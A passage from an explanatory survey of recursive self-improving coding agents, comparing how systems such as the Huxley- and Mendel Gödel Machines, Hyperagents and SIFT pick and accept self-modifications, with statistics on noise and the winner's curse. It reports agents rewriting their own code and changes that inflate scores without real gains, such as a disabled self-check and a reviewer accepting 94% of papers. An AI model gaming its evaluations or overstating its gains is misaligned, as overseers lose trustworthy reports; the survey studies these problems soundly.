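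*VERSE* found that such experiments work better when good diagnoses guide them. Its full system added 4.0 points to the system of *Agentic Harness Engineering*, but lost 2.2 of those points when the diagnosis reports were cut down. With the reduced reports, the modifier ran more than three times as many experiments but ended with a weaker agent.

### Comparing runs in the Mendel Gödel Machine

A single failure log leaves it unclear whether the agent has a lasting weakness or just had trouble with one task. An archive could help, because it holds the same agent's attempts at other tasks and other agents' attempts at the same task. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses some of this evidence by sharing experience between branches. It chooses two parents at a time and produces two children.

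Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the modifier specific comparisons. They keep the search procedure of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose modifier sees one failure at a time as in DGM, and add two other kinds of feedback:

- In reaction-norm mutation, the modifier sees one agent's runs on two tasks, at least one of them a failure, and looks for a pattern. The name comes from the biological term for how one genotype turns out in different environments.
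- In cross-lineage hybridization, it sees runs by agents from two lineages on the same task. If one agent succeeded, the other has to work out what it did better and adapt that behaviour to its own code. The system does not copy code between them.

When all three kinds of feedback are available, the system uses a single log 10% of the time and each kind of comparison 45% of the time. The comparisons need no additional benchmark runs, since the logs are already in the archive.

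In one case, two lineages had failed a JavaScript task about chess queens. A later agent in one of them learned to treat the tests as a strict specification, matching function names and error messages exactly, and its descendants solved the task. The modifier then compared a successful run with a failed one from the other lineage, and the resulting child also solved the task.

Liu and colleagues compared their system, the Mendel Gödel Machine, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and starting agent for both. Each system got 200 task evaluations and 24 modifications. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent solved 68.3%, more than DGM's best agent had solved on its 200 tasks with an older model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine to 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was much wider on a Polyglot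 subset of the same size, where the starting agent solved 50.8%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which works from single logs, raised this to 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine, which works from comparisons, raised it to 93.2%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's final agent did as well on the full benchmark, solving 210 of 225 tasks.

The ablations make the Polyglot result harder to interpret. The system reached 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization, compared with 77.9% from single logs. Almost all of the 15-point advantage therefore appeared only when both comparisons were available. They may reinforce each other, but a lucky run could produce the same pattern, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

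They also give a theoretical argument, using a model in which an agent has L components, each either correct or defective. A task needs k of these components, and the agent fails it if any of those k is defective. The modifier picks one component that might explain the failure and, if it is defective, repairs it with probability s. After a single failure, any of the k components could be the cause, so if only one is defective, the chance of a repair is s/k.

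Now suppose two failed tasks share a defect. The modifier can then limit its search to the components that both tasks need, of which there are on average

1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1).

With the simulation's values of L = 100 and k = 5, this leaves 1.16 suspects instead of 5, which raises the chance of a repair from 0.2s to about 0.86s. A successful run by another agent can narrow the search in a similar way. If it rules out three of the five components, the chance is 0.5s.

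Liu and colleagues state four assumptions that the argument depends on. Failures must come from only a few defects, the failures compared must share a cause, the other agent's run must be informative, and the modifier must be able to use the comparison.

The assumption that two failed tasks share a cause is strong, even within the model. If 10 of the 100 components are defective and each task needs a random five, only about one in seven pairs of failed tasks shares a defect. In the other pairs, any components that both tasks need are sound, so the comparison misdirects the modifier. Common causes may be more likely in real agents than in this random model, since a clumsy editing tool can make many tasks fail. The simulation doesn't test how much comparisons help, because Liu and colleagues set the benefit in advance, making the chance of a repair between 1 and 2 times what it is with a single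 log. At a ratio of 1, where comparisons give no extra benefit, their system did about as well as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

Liu and colleagues tested the assumption about the modifier's ability by repeating the SWE-bench experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model that specialises in coding but scores lower on science and mathematics questions. Its starting agent solved 33.3% of the tasks. This rose to 40.0% with single logs and 41.7% with comparisons, a difference of one task between the two methods. Their explanation is that the model could write the code for a change but was worse at working out from the logs what needed changing.

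## How are alternative modifications compared by the reward they are expected to bring?

A benchmark score measures how well an agent works now, but not how good a starting point it is for later changes. Suppose one change splits an agent's tangled code into small, clearly named files. The agent fixes no more bugs than before, but every later edit becomes easier. Another change adds a long list of hints for one kind of task, which raises the current score but clutters the prompt for every later version. A system that compares the two changes by score will choose the hints. To choose better, it has to estimate each change's eventual benefit, including gains from later changes that build on it.

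### Scoring an improver by its results

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, took a first step in this direction. They worked with improvers, which are programs that use a language model to improve other programs. An improver I takes a utility function u, a starting solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution. Its meta-utility is the average utility of the solutions it produces over a set D of tasks:

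û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D.

If an improver's solutions to three tasks score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its meta-utility is the average, 0.7. All improvers start from the same solutions, so the one with the highest meta-utility also improved them the most on average.

An improver is itself a program, and meta-utility is itself a utility function, so an improver can work on its own code. STOP repeats this step:

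Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L).

The first improver prompts the model for several new versions of a program and returns the one with the highest utility. When improving itself, it prompts the model for several new improvers, runs each one on the tasks and returns the one whose solutions score best.

The main test task was to predict labels for strings of bits from examples, some of them mislabelled. With GPT-4, average performance on new instances rose over the first few rounds. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral it fell, and only 12% of GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. One improver from the GPT-4 runs also beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. On a logic problem called 3SAT, its solutions scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original improver, but on an assignment problem the difference was only 1.5 points.

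Zelikman and colleagues reasoned that an improver that is good at improving other programs is more likely to be good at improving itself, but warned that this need not hold. For example, GPT-3.5 proposed an improver that gives each line of a program a small chance of having text replaced. If that chance were 1%, a 20-line solution would stay unchanged 82% of the time, but a 200-line improver only 13% of the time. Such an improver could do acceptable work on short programs and still break its own code.

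### Judging an agent by its lineage

STOP scores an improver by the solutions it produces, and doesn't count the improvers that will come after it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) uses an agent's descendants as evidence instead. Wang and colleagues treat self-modification as the growth of a tree, with the starting agent at the root and each modified version as a child of the agent that made it. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, as the utility that the best agent in its lineage is expected to have when the search ends:

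CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], where a′ ranges over a and all its descendants at the end.

The expectation averages over the ways the search could continue. This version of the formula assumes that the system can identify the best agent when the search ends.

Nobody can observe CMP during the search, so HGM estimates it by pooling test results:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in a's lineage / all tests in a's lineage.

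Take an invented case with two agents, A and B, which have two children each:

| Agent | Own tests passed | First child | Second child | Whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Agent A scores higher than agent B, but A's children score lower than A, while B's children score much higher than B. HGM would favor building on B, whereas a system that compares only the agents' own scores would favor A.

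The estimate is an average, whereas CMP depends on the best descendant, so a lineage with one excellent agent and many poor ones looks worse than it should. HGM reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well, which gives them more weight in the pooled success rate. For example, if one agent in a lineage passes 32 of 40 tests and two others pass 1 of 5 each, the plain average of their success rates is 40%, but the pooled rate is 34 of 50, or 68%, which is closer to the best agent's 80%.

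### Thompson sampling

HGM selects lineages by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options with unknown success rates. For each option, the method keeps a probability distribution over its possible success rates. It then draws one random value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Always choosing the lineage with the highest estimate could mean that a good lineage with a few unlucky results is never chosen again.

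If all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible at the start, the distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). After one success and one failure, this distribution is wide and centred on 0.5. After 100 of each, it is still centred on 0.5, but almost all draws fall between 0.43 and 0.57. An option with few results therefore gets a high draw fairly often and is tried again. As results accumulate, its draws settle near its true success rate, so a poor option rarely has the highest draw.

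HGM chooses which agent to modify next by drawing a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution based on its lineage counts, then picking the agent with the highest draw. In the example, A's distribution is Beta(22, 30), with a mean of 0.42, and B's is Beta(31, 21), with a mean of 0.60. B's draw is higher about 96% of the time. The real procedure compares every agent in the tree, and would often pick one of B's successful children instead of B.

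HGM also makes the choice less random as the search goes on. It multiplies both parameters of each distribution by the total budget divided by the remaining budget. With half the budget left, both parameters are doubled, and B then beats A more than 99% of the time.

### Which agent to modify and which to test

DGM and SICA test each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it is created. They can keep testing an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row before they return to an older, more promising one. In HGM, each step is either one modification or one test of one agent on one task.

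To choose which agent to test, HGM runs Thompson sampling on each agent's own results and ignores those of its relatives. In the example, A's draw would then beat B's about 82% of the time, so HGM would usually modify B and usually test A. This makes sense because a modification should go to the lineage most likely to produce a better agent, while tests should identify which existing agent is best to return at the end.

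A further rule determines when to add an agent. If the system has run N tests and has m agents, it makes a new one when

N^0.6 ≥ m.

With 10 agents, the method must have run 47 tests in total before it makes the eleventh. A budget of 800 tests allows about 55 agents, with fewer than 15 tests each on average. If every agent got 60 tests, the same budget would cover 13 agents.

At the end, HGM has to choose between agents that have taken very different numbers of tests. It returns the agent whose distribution has the highest value at a low percentile, which was the 1st in the experiments. This value is the success rate that the agent exceeds with 99% probability, given its results. It is about 53% for an agent that passed 9 of 10 tests and about 60% for one that passed 45 of 60. HGM would return the second agent, although it passed 75% of its tests and the first passed 90%.

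In practice HGM runs many of these steps in parallel, which makes an agent's first results too favourable because easy tasks tend to finish sooner. Wang and colleagues saw many agents succeed on their first ten tasks, after which their success rates dropped quickly. The bias was barely visible after more than 50 tests, but most agents get far fewer, so it probably affects many of the comparisons.

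### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, which accepts a change only after proving that it is useful. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's utility counts, and there is no reward before the search ends.
- Utility is performance on evaluation tasks, and trials are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test happens or what came before.
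- The search for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

The formal version also assumes that the budget is finite and known, and that the machine has full knowledge of the utility function.

In this setting, the machine must choose whether to continue from its current agent or from one modified child, and it can't return to earlier ancestors. The final agent will therefore be the chosen agent or one of its descendants. The value of a choice is the expected utility of that final agent, which CMP measures. So choosing the agent with the higher CMP is optimal, and a Gödel machine that could prove which CMP is higher would make the same choice.

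The theorem shows why CMP is a sensible target, but it doesn't guarantee how well HGM will do, because HGM only estimates CMP. Its assumptions also remove much of what makes the original problem hard, namely that Schmidhuber's machine has only one lifetime and uses up some of it searching for proofs.

### Does the lineage estimate predict later success?

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues used the finished trees to find the highest success rate among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They calculated how strongly each system's measure correlated with that rate. For SICA and DGM, the measure was the agent's own score.

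An agent's lineage includes its best descendant, so HGM's estimate would contain part of the outcome it was supposed to predict. To correct this, Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained the best descendant. In the example, B's best descendant is its second child, with 11 of 15, so the prediction for B would use only the first child's 10 of 15. The prediction would be 0.67 and the outcome 0.73. For A, the prediction would be 0.27 and the outcome 0.33.

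On the 60 SWE-bench tasks from DGM's first two test stages, and on Polyglot, the correlations were:

| Benchmark and weighting | HGM | SICA | DGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.778 | 0.444 | 0.285 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.444 | 0.406 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.274 | 0.383 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.274 | 0.357 |

The weighted figures count predictions based on more tests more heavily. Wang and colleagues call the weak correlations for the first two systems the "metaproductivity-performance mismatch". An agent's own score gives some information about its descendants, but not much.

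HGM's advantage depends on the weighting. On SWE-bench it is large with weights, but without them HGM's correlation is only 0.512, against 0.444 for SICA. Each system's figures also seem to come from its own tree, so some of the difference could be due to the trees. An agent with only one child has no data left to predict from once the best branch is removed, so the test covers agents that already have several branches. For a new agent without children, HGM's estimate is just the agent's own score, which is the same information DGM uses.

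### Final scores and computing time

In the main comparison, all three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 task evaluations. On SWE-bench, they used GPT-5 to write the changes and the cheaper GPT-5 mini to attempt the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
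| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, HGM's final agent solved 34 tasks and DGM's solved 32. A lead of two tasks is too small to show that HGM finds better agents. SICA's result isn't a fair comparison, because after 360 evaluations it kept producing prompts too long for the model. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) later compared HGM and DGM on 60 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where HGM led by less than two percentage points.

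The saving in computing time is much clearer. HGM used 58% fewer CPU-hours than DGM on SWE-bench and 85% fewer on Polyglot. But HGM differs from DGM in several ways, and some of the saving comes from running modifications and tests in parallel, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lineage estimate contributed to either result.

Wang and colleagues also ran HGM on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 evaluations and a simpler starting agent. The number of solved tasks rose from 266 to 307. This increase is better evidence that the method works at all, though DGM and SICA were not run at that scale.

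### Measuring the ability to improve

DGM assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. This assumption has little support outside programming, since learning to write better poems doesn't teach an agent to edit software. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends DGM to tasks outside programming. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code.

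To measure how good a meta agent is at its job, Zhang and colleagues let it work for a fixed number of steps and look at the result. A meta agent M gets a starting task agent A and may produce up to k new task agents. Then

imp@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of A.

The best new agent is chosen on separate validation tasks. M stays fixed throughout, so the measure doesn't mix M's present ability with what M might later become.

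They applied the measure to hyperagents that had evolved on two other problems: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. From each of five runs they needed one hyperagent to carry over, and they picked it by its descendants rather than its score. The growth score of agent i is

G(i) = average of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d over all descendants j,

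where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. The discount favours agents whose descendants improve quickly. Suppose an agent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.45, and a grandchild scores 0.70. Its growth score is (0.06 − 0.03 + 0.072) / 3 = 0.034.

Unlike HGM's estimate, the growth score subtracts the agent's own score. An agent that scores 0 and has children at 0.3 gets a higher growth score than one at 0.6 with children at 0.65, whereas HGM's estimate would rank the second lineage higher. HGM's estimate is usually more sensible for finding the best final agent. The growth score is more useful for finding a good modifier, although it favours agents that start low because they have more room to improve.

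### Did the ability carry over to a new domain?

The new domain was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues gave each meta agent 50 steps and repeated every condition five times. The median improvement was 0.0 with the original hyperagent and 0.630 with the hyperagents from the earlier runs. Agents from a version of DGM adapted by hand to the two earlier problems gained nothing.

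They then carried over only one part of the hyperagent at a time:

| What carried over | Median improvement | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the meta agent. The evolved hyperagents had written themselves a memory for lessons and tools for tracking scores across generations. In one memory entry, they had recorded that an earlier change made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers.

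This experiment is close to what Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call a swap test, which gives an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compares what they produce. They consider this the evidence needed to claim that the improver got better, since a higher final score could come from a longer search. Of 26 studies that made such a claim, only 4 made this comparison. The budget in *Hyperagents* is equal only in steps, and an evolved meta agent may have used more computing by calling the language model more often within each step.

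The starting task agent scored zero because it didn't produce its grades in the required format, not because its underlying model couldn't grade at all, so part of the 0.63 gain comes from fixing the output. The original meta agent rarely made even this fix within 50 steps, so the difference in ability is real, but it is weaker evidence of skill at improving an agent that already works.

The head start nearly disappeared over a longer period. When the hyperagents could keep modifying both of their parts for 200 steps, those from the earlier runs reached a median of 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ability carried over and sped up progress, but the experiment doesn't show that it led to better agents in the end.

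In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. In every run, the hyperagents started with random choice and developed a form of the upper confidence bound, a well-known method that adds a bonus for agents with few children. The average test score on paper review and robot design was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rewritten rules and 0.532 with the usual human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

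### Forecasting a change before testing it

Lineage measures need descendants, which take time and money to produce. Another approach is to predict a change's effect before running any tests. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecaster to Hyperagents. This program shows a language model the draft change, the current agent's results and the record of earlier changes. The model then predicts the outcome of each task, distinguishing wrong answers from missing ones because they need different repairs.

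The system averages the forecasts and subtracts the forecaster's average past error. If the result is below the current agent's score, the meta agent sees the forecast and gets one chance to revise the draft. Suppose the current agent scores 0.30 and the forecast for a draft is 0.34, but forecasts have been 0.06 too high on average. The corrected forecast is 0.28, so the meta agent revises the draft. The system tests the changed agent whatever the final forecast is, so it can't discard a good change because of a wrong forecast alone.

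The meta agent also rewrites the forecaster from time to time. A new version replaces the old one only if it predicts the next batch of changes better. On Polyglot, rewritten versions predicted task outcomes better in 19 of 28 comparisons.

On 166 coding tasks not used in the search, agents from this system scored a median of 13.25 percentage points higher than the starting agent (about 22 more tasks), compared with 5.42 points for ordinary Hyperagents (about 9 more tasks). But the forecasts also use tokens. Xie and colleagues averaged the best score found so far over the whole run. This average was 46% higher than for Hyperagents with the same number of generations, but only 11% higher with the same number of tokens.

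### Comparing the code of two agents

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) describes SIFT, a system that has a language model predict which of two agents is more likely to perform better. The model is given the complete code of both agents, but no benchmark tasks or results. It compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive.

SIFT turns the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. Each agent i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that the judge prefers i to j is

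θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

An agent with strength 2 should beat an agent with strength 1 in two out of three comparisons. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons. It also adds a small number of fictitious wins in both directions for every pair, because otherwise a new agent that hadn't yet lost would get infinite strength.

The chance that SIFT modifies an agent next is proportional to

e^(−(judge rank + accuracy rank)) / (1 + v),

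where the best rank is 0 and v is the number of times the agent has already been a parent. An agent that is first for the judge, fourth in accuracy and has never been a parent has a weight of e⁻³, or 0.050. One that is third for the judge, first in accuracy and has been a parent twice has e⁻² / 3, or 0.045. While an agent waits for its test, it borrows its parent's accuracy, so SIFT can build on it before it has any results of its own.

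Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, whereas a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. Fu and colleagues also criticise HGM for testing agents on different random tasks, since easier tasks may make an agent look good. SIFT tests all agents on the same subset of tasks.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, with o3-mini attempting the tasks, SIFT raised the score from 14.2% to 35.1%. Three more runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. DGM had reached 30.7%, though with a different model writing the changes. Without the judge, SIFT reached 29.8%, so most of the gain came from the rest of the system. With Qwen3-Coder-30B as the coding model, SIFT reached 31.1% or 32.0%, depending on the judge, only slightly above the 30.5% reported for HGM.

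The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with measured accuracy. On Polyglot, the rank correlation was 0.68 when the judge was given complete files, but only about 0.40 when it was given just the list of changes. On Terminal-Bench, it was 0.72 with a strong judge and 0.71 with a weaker one. These figures measure how well the judge predicts an agent's own performance, not that of its descendants. Fu and colleagues give one example of the latter, a run in which the judge ranked agent 17 first although others had higher accuracy, and its child, agent 25, reached the highest accuracy of all, 42%. A single case can't show that the judge can generally identify agents whose descendants will perform well.

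The judge may be most useful for catching changes that only seem to help. In the Terminal-Bench search, the highest-scoring agent had solved 19 of 50 tasks. One of its main additions was a procedure for checking its own work, but a default setting left it switched off. The judge detected this in the code and wrote that the procedure "likely does nothing on default runs". In three new tests on all 89 tasks, this agent solved 25 on average, one fewer than the starting agent. The agent the judge ranked highest had solved only 18 of the 50 tasks during the search, but averaged 32.7 of the 89.

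## How can a real gain be told from a lucky score?

If an agent solves 30 of 60 benchmark tasks, its true success rate is probably near 50%, but 44% or 56% would also fit the result. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a score from the true rate. For an agent with success rate p on n randomly drawn tasks, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If an agent's true success rate is 50% and it is tested on 60 tasks, the standard error of its score is 6.5 percentage points, and about one score in three differs from the true rate by more than that. If two such agents take separate tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 9.1 points. A measured gain of 5 points on 60 tasks is therefore weak evidence of an improvement.

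Robeyns and colleagues reported that versions 12, 13 and 14 of SICA scored 44%, 27% and 53% on the same 50 SWE-bench tasks. By the formula, the drop is 1.8 standard errors and the rise is 2.8, so chance could explain the drop but probably not the whole rise. Version 13 may really have been worse, or something may have affected many tasks at once, such as slow responses from the model under SICA's five-minute limit. Running version 13 again would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

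### Noise between identical runs

The standard error includes luck in both which tasks the benchmark contains and how the agent's runs go. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, isolated the second kind by running coding agents ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation across runs was typically 1.5 points, which would correspond to about 4.3 points on 60 tasks of similar difficulty.

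Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model always pick the most likely token, but the scores still varied. Small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, can change a token, and every later token depends on it. On one task from the Django project, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

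Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a reliable comparison needs. An evaluator must run each agent about 9 times on all 500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain with a conventional 5% significance test. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs per agent. The same calculation for a 5-point gain on 60 tasks gives about 12 runs per agent, which would cost $4,200 per agent at DGM's price of $350 for 60 tasks.

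Newer models can be just as variable. Over three runs per model on *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work on web applications, the standard deviation of the overall grade was about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, but only 0.004 for Claude Fable 5. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recounts a similar problem years earlier in deep reinforcement learning, where comparisons based on a few runs proved so unreliable that interval estimates became the recommended practice.

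### Why the best score is too high

If 20 agents each have a 40% chance of solving any task and each attempts 60 tasks, their scores will scatter around 40%, and the highest will be about 52% on average. The agent with that score is no better than the others and would average 40% on a new test. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse.

When the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out how large the other part is. Suppose a round produces K candidates whose true gains have a standard deviation of s, and the test adds an independent error with a standard deviation of e to each. If both are normally distributed, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

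κ × e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. With s = 3 points, e = 4 points and four candidates, the winner measures about 5.2 points above the average candidate but is really only 1.9 points above it. The remaining 3.3 points are inflation. With sixteen candidates, the inflation rises to 5.7 points, so a wider search makes the winning score less trustworthy.

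Hu and Tang let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three kinds of task: classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. Another 600 held-out items gave a closer estimate of the true accuracy. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, but only 1 to 5 points above it with 256. The model's examples of failures came from a separate pool, so it could not have tailored its rewrites to the selection items.

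The problem was worse when the starting instruction was already competent and left little room for real gains. Hu and Tang tested this with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, both in their own loop and in GEPA, a published prompt optimiser:

| Method and task | Selection items | Measured gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own loop, TREC | 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| Own loop, TREC | 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Own loop, Banking77 | 16 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
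| Own loop, Banking77 | 256 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The gains are in percentage points. With 16 items, the loop reported large improvements on both tasks and achieved essentially none.

One remedy is to score the first and current versions on items that play no part in selection. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 selection items, 64 such items removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. But the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, barely more than the remaining error, so a check of this size is better for correcting an average over many runs than for judging whether one run succeeded.

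### The drop in DGM's Polyglot score

In Zhang and colleagues' Polyglot run, the starting agent scored about 14% on both the 50 selection tasks and the full benchmark. The best agent scored 38.0% on the selection tasks and 30.7% on the full benchmark, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, about two thirds of its original size.

The winner's curse predicts this pattern. DGM picked the best agent for its high score on the 50 tasks, whereas nobody had picked the starting agent for its score. But there are other possible causes:

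- The modifier worked from failures on those same tasks, so its changes may suit them better than the rest of the benchmark. The starting agent would show no drop in this case either.
- The 50 tasks may be easier for an agent with better tools, even though they were no easier for the starting agent.
- The gap may be ordinary sampling error. At a success rate of 30.7%, the standard error on 50 tasks is 6.5 points, so a gap of 7.3 points would not be unusual even for an agent chosen at random.

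Running the best agent several more times on the same 50 tasks would show how much of the gap came from luck in the runs. Any remaining gap would have to come from how well the agent suits those tasks.

### Keeping every change that scores higher

The simplest acceptance rule, often called greedy acceptance, keeps a candidate whenever it scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose a useless change alters the outcome of 10 tasks, and each altered task is equally likely to go from failure to success or the other way. The candidate comes out ahead if at least six of the ten go its way, which has a probability of

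(1 − 252/1024) / 2 = 0.377,

because 252 of the 1,024 possible outcomes are ties. A run with 20 such proposals would therefore keep about 7.5 of them. Each would enter the record as an improvement.

A larger benchmark helps greedy acceptance reject harmful changes, but not changes with no effect on average. If the candidate has only a 40% chance of doing better on each task whose result is altered, greedy acceptance keeps the change 17% of the time when it alters 10 tasks and 7% when it alters 40. For a change with no average effect, altering 40 tasks instead of 10 makes ties rarer and raises the probability that it wins to 44%.

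*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares a self-modifying agent that uses a greedy rule to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one data set and keeps whatever comes out significant. Better proposals would reduce the problem, but Hu and Tang found that they quickly become scarce. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task.

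### Why reused tasks spoil an ordinary test

An evaluator could require a gain to be statistically significant. Under a 5% significance test, a useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing. But this holds only if the candidate was fixed before anyone looked at the results on the test tasks, and self-modifying agents usually violate that condition.

The system may pick the best of several candidate changes and then judge it by the same results used to pick it. If four useless changes each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%.

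Second, results on the tasks influence later proposals. Suppose the modifier reads the logs of five failed tasks and adds a hint for each. The next candidate will probably solve some of those five even if the hints are useless everywhere else. The calculation behind the 5% is then wrong, because it assumes that wins and losses are equally likely when there is no real gain. Even a modifier that never sees the tasks starts from an incumbent chosen for its earlier results on them.

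In Hu and Tang's runs, reusing the selection set also made later changes harder to accept, because an incumbent with a lucky score on that set is hard to beat there. They call this lock-in, and it may block harmful changes as well as some real improvements. In a small experiment with three runs per condition, they drew a new selection set of 64 items each round. The system then accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but gained only 14.4 points on held-out items instead of 21.3. New tasks make each test valid again, but greedily accepting any change that scores higher still isn't a good rule.

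### Comparing agents task by task

Before making the acceptance rule stricter, an evaluator can get more information from the same runs by comparing the agents task by task. If both agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails are evidence of which agent is better. McNemar's test, a standard method from 1947, is based on this idea.

In the invented example at the start, the incumbent solved 20 of 50 tasks and the candidate solved 23. If each agent had been tested on a different sample of 50 tasks, the standard error of the 6-point difference would be 9.9 points. With the same 50 tasks for both, and with the candidate solving eight that the incumbent failed and failing five that the incumbent solved, it is 7.2 points. The comparison is more precise because neither agent can happen to get easier tasks.

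But the evidence is weak. If the candidate were no better than the incumbent, each of the 13 tasks on which they differ would be a fair coin toss, and the candidate would win eight or more of them 29% of the time. A conventional 5% test would require at least ten wins.

Such a test also needs the number of tasks to be fixed in advance. Checking a conventional 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive to about 19%. Stopping early would still be useful, because every extra task costs money.

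### PACE: betting on the candidate

PACE, which ZayxShawn published in June 2026, is a paired test that an evaluator may stop at any time. It works as follows:

1. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same task. If both solve it or both fail, the evaluator ignores the result.
2. The evaluator keeps a score, which starts at 1. If only the candidate solves the task, the evaluator multiplies the score by 1.5. If only the incumbent solves it, the evaluator multiplies the score by 0.5.
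3. If the score reaches 20, the system accepts the candidate at once. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate.

The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 when the candidate wins a differing task and by 0.5 when it loses, like the money of a gambler who always bets half of it on the candidate. Seven straight wins are not enough for acceptance (1.5⁷ = 17.1), but eight are (1.5⁸ = 25.6). After one loss, nine wins give only 0.5 × 1.5⁹ = 19.2, so the candidate needs ten. In the example with eight wins and five losses, the final score is 25.6 / 32 = 0.8, below the starting value.

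The threshold of 20 comes from the error rate of 5%, or one in 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each differing task with a probability of at most one half. When the probability is exactly one half, each bet multiplies the score by an average of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, so the score stays the same on average. If 1,000 such candidates each start with 1 unit of money and stop as soon as they have 20, their total should still average 1,000 because the bets are fair. If more than 50 of them reached 20 on average, those alone would hold more than 1,000. So on average at most 50 of the 1,000, or 5%, can ever reach the threshold.

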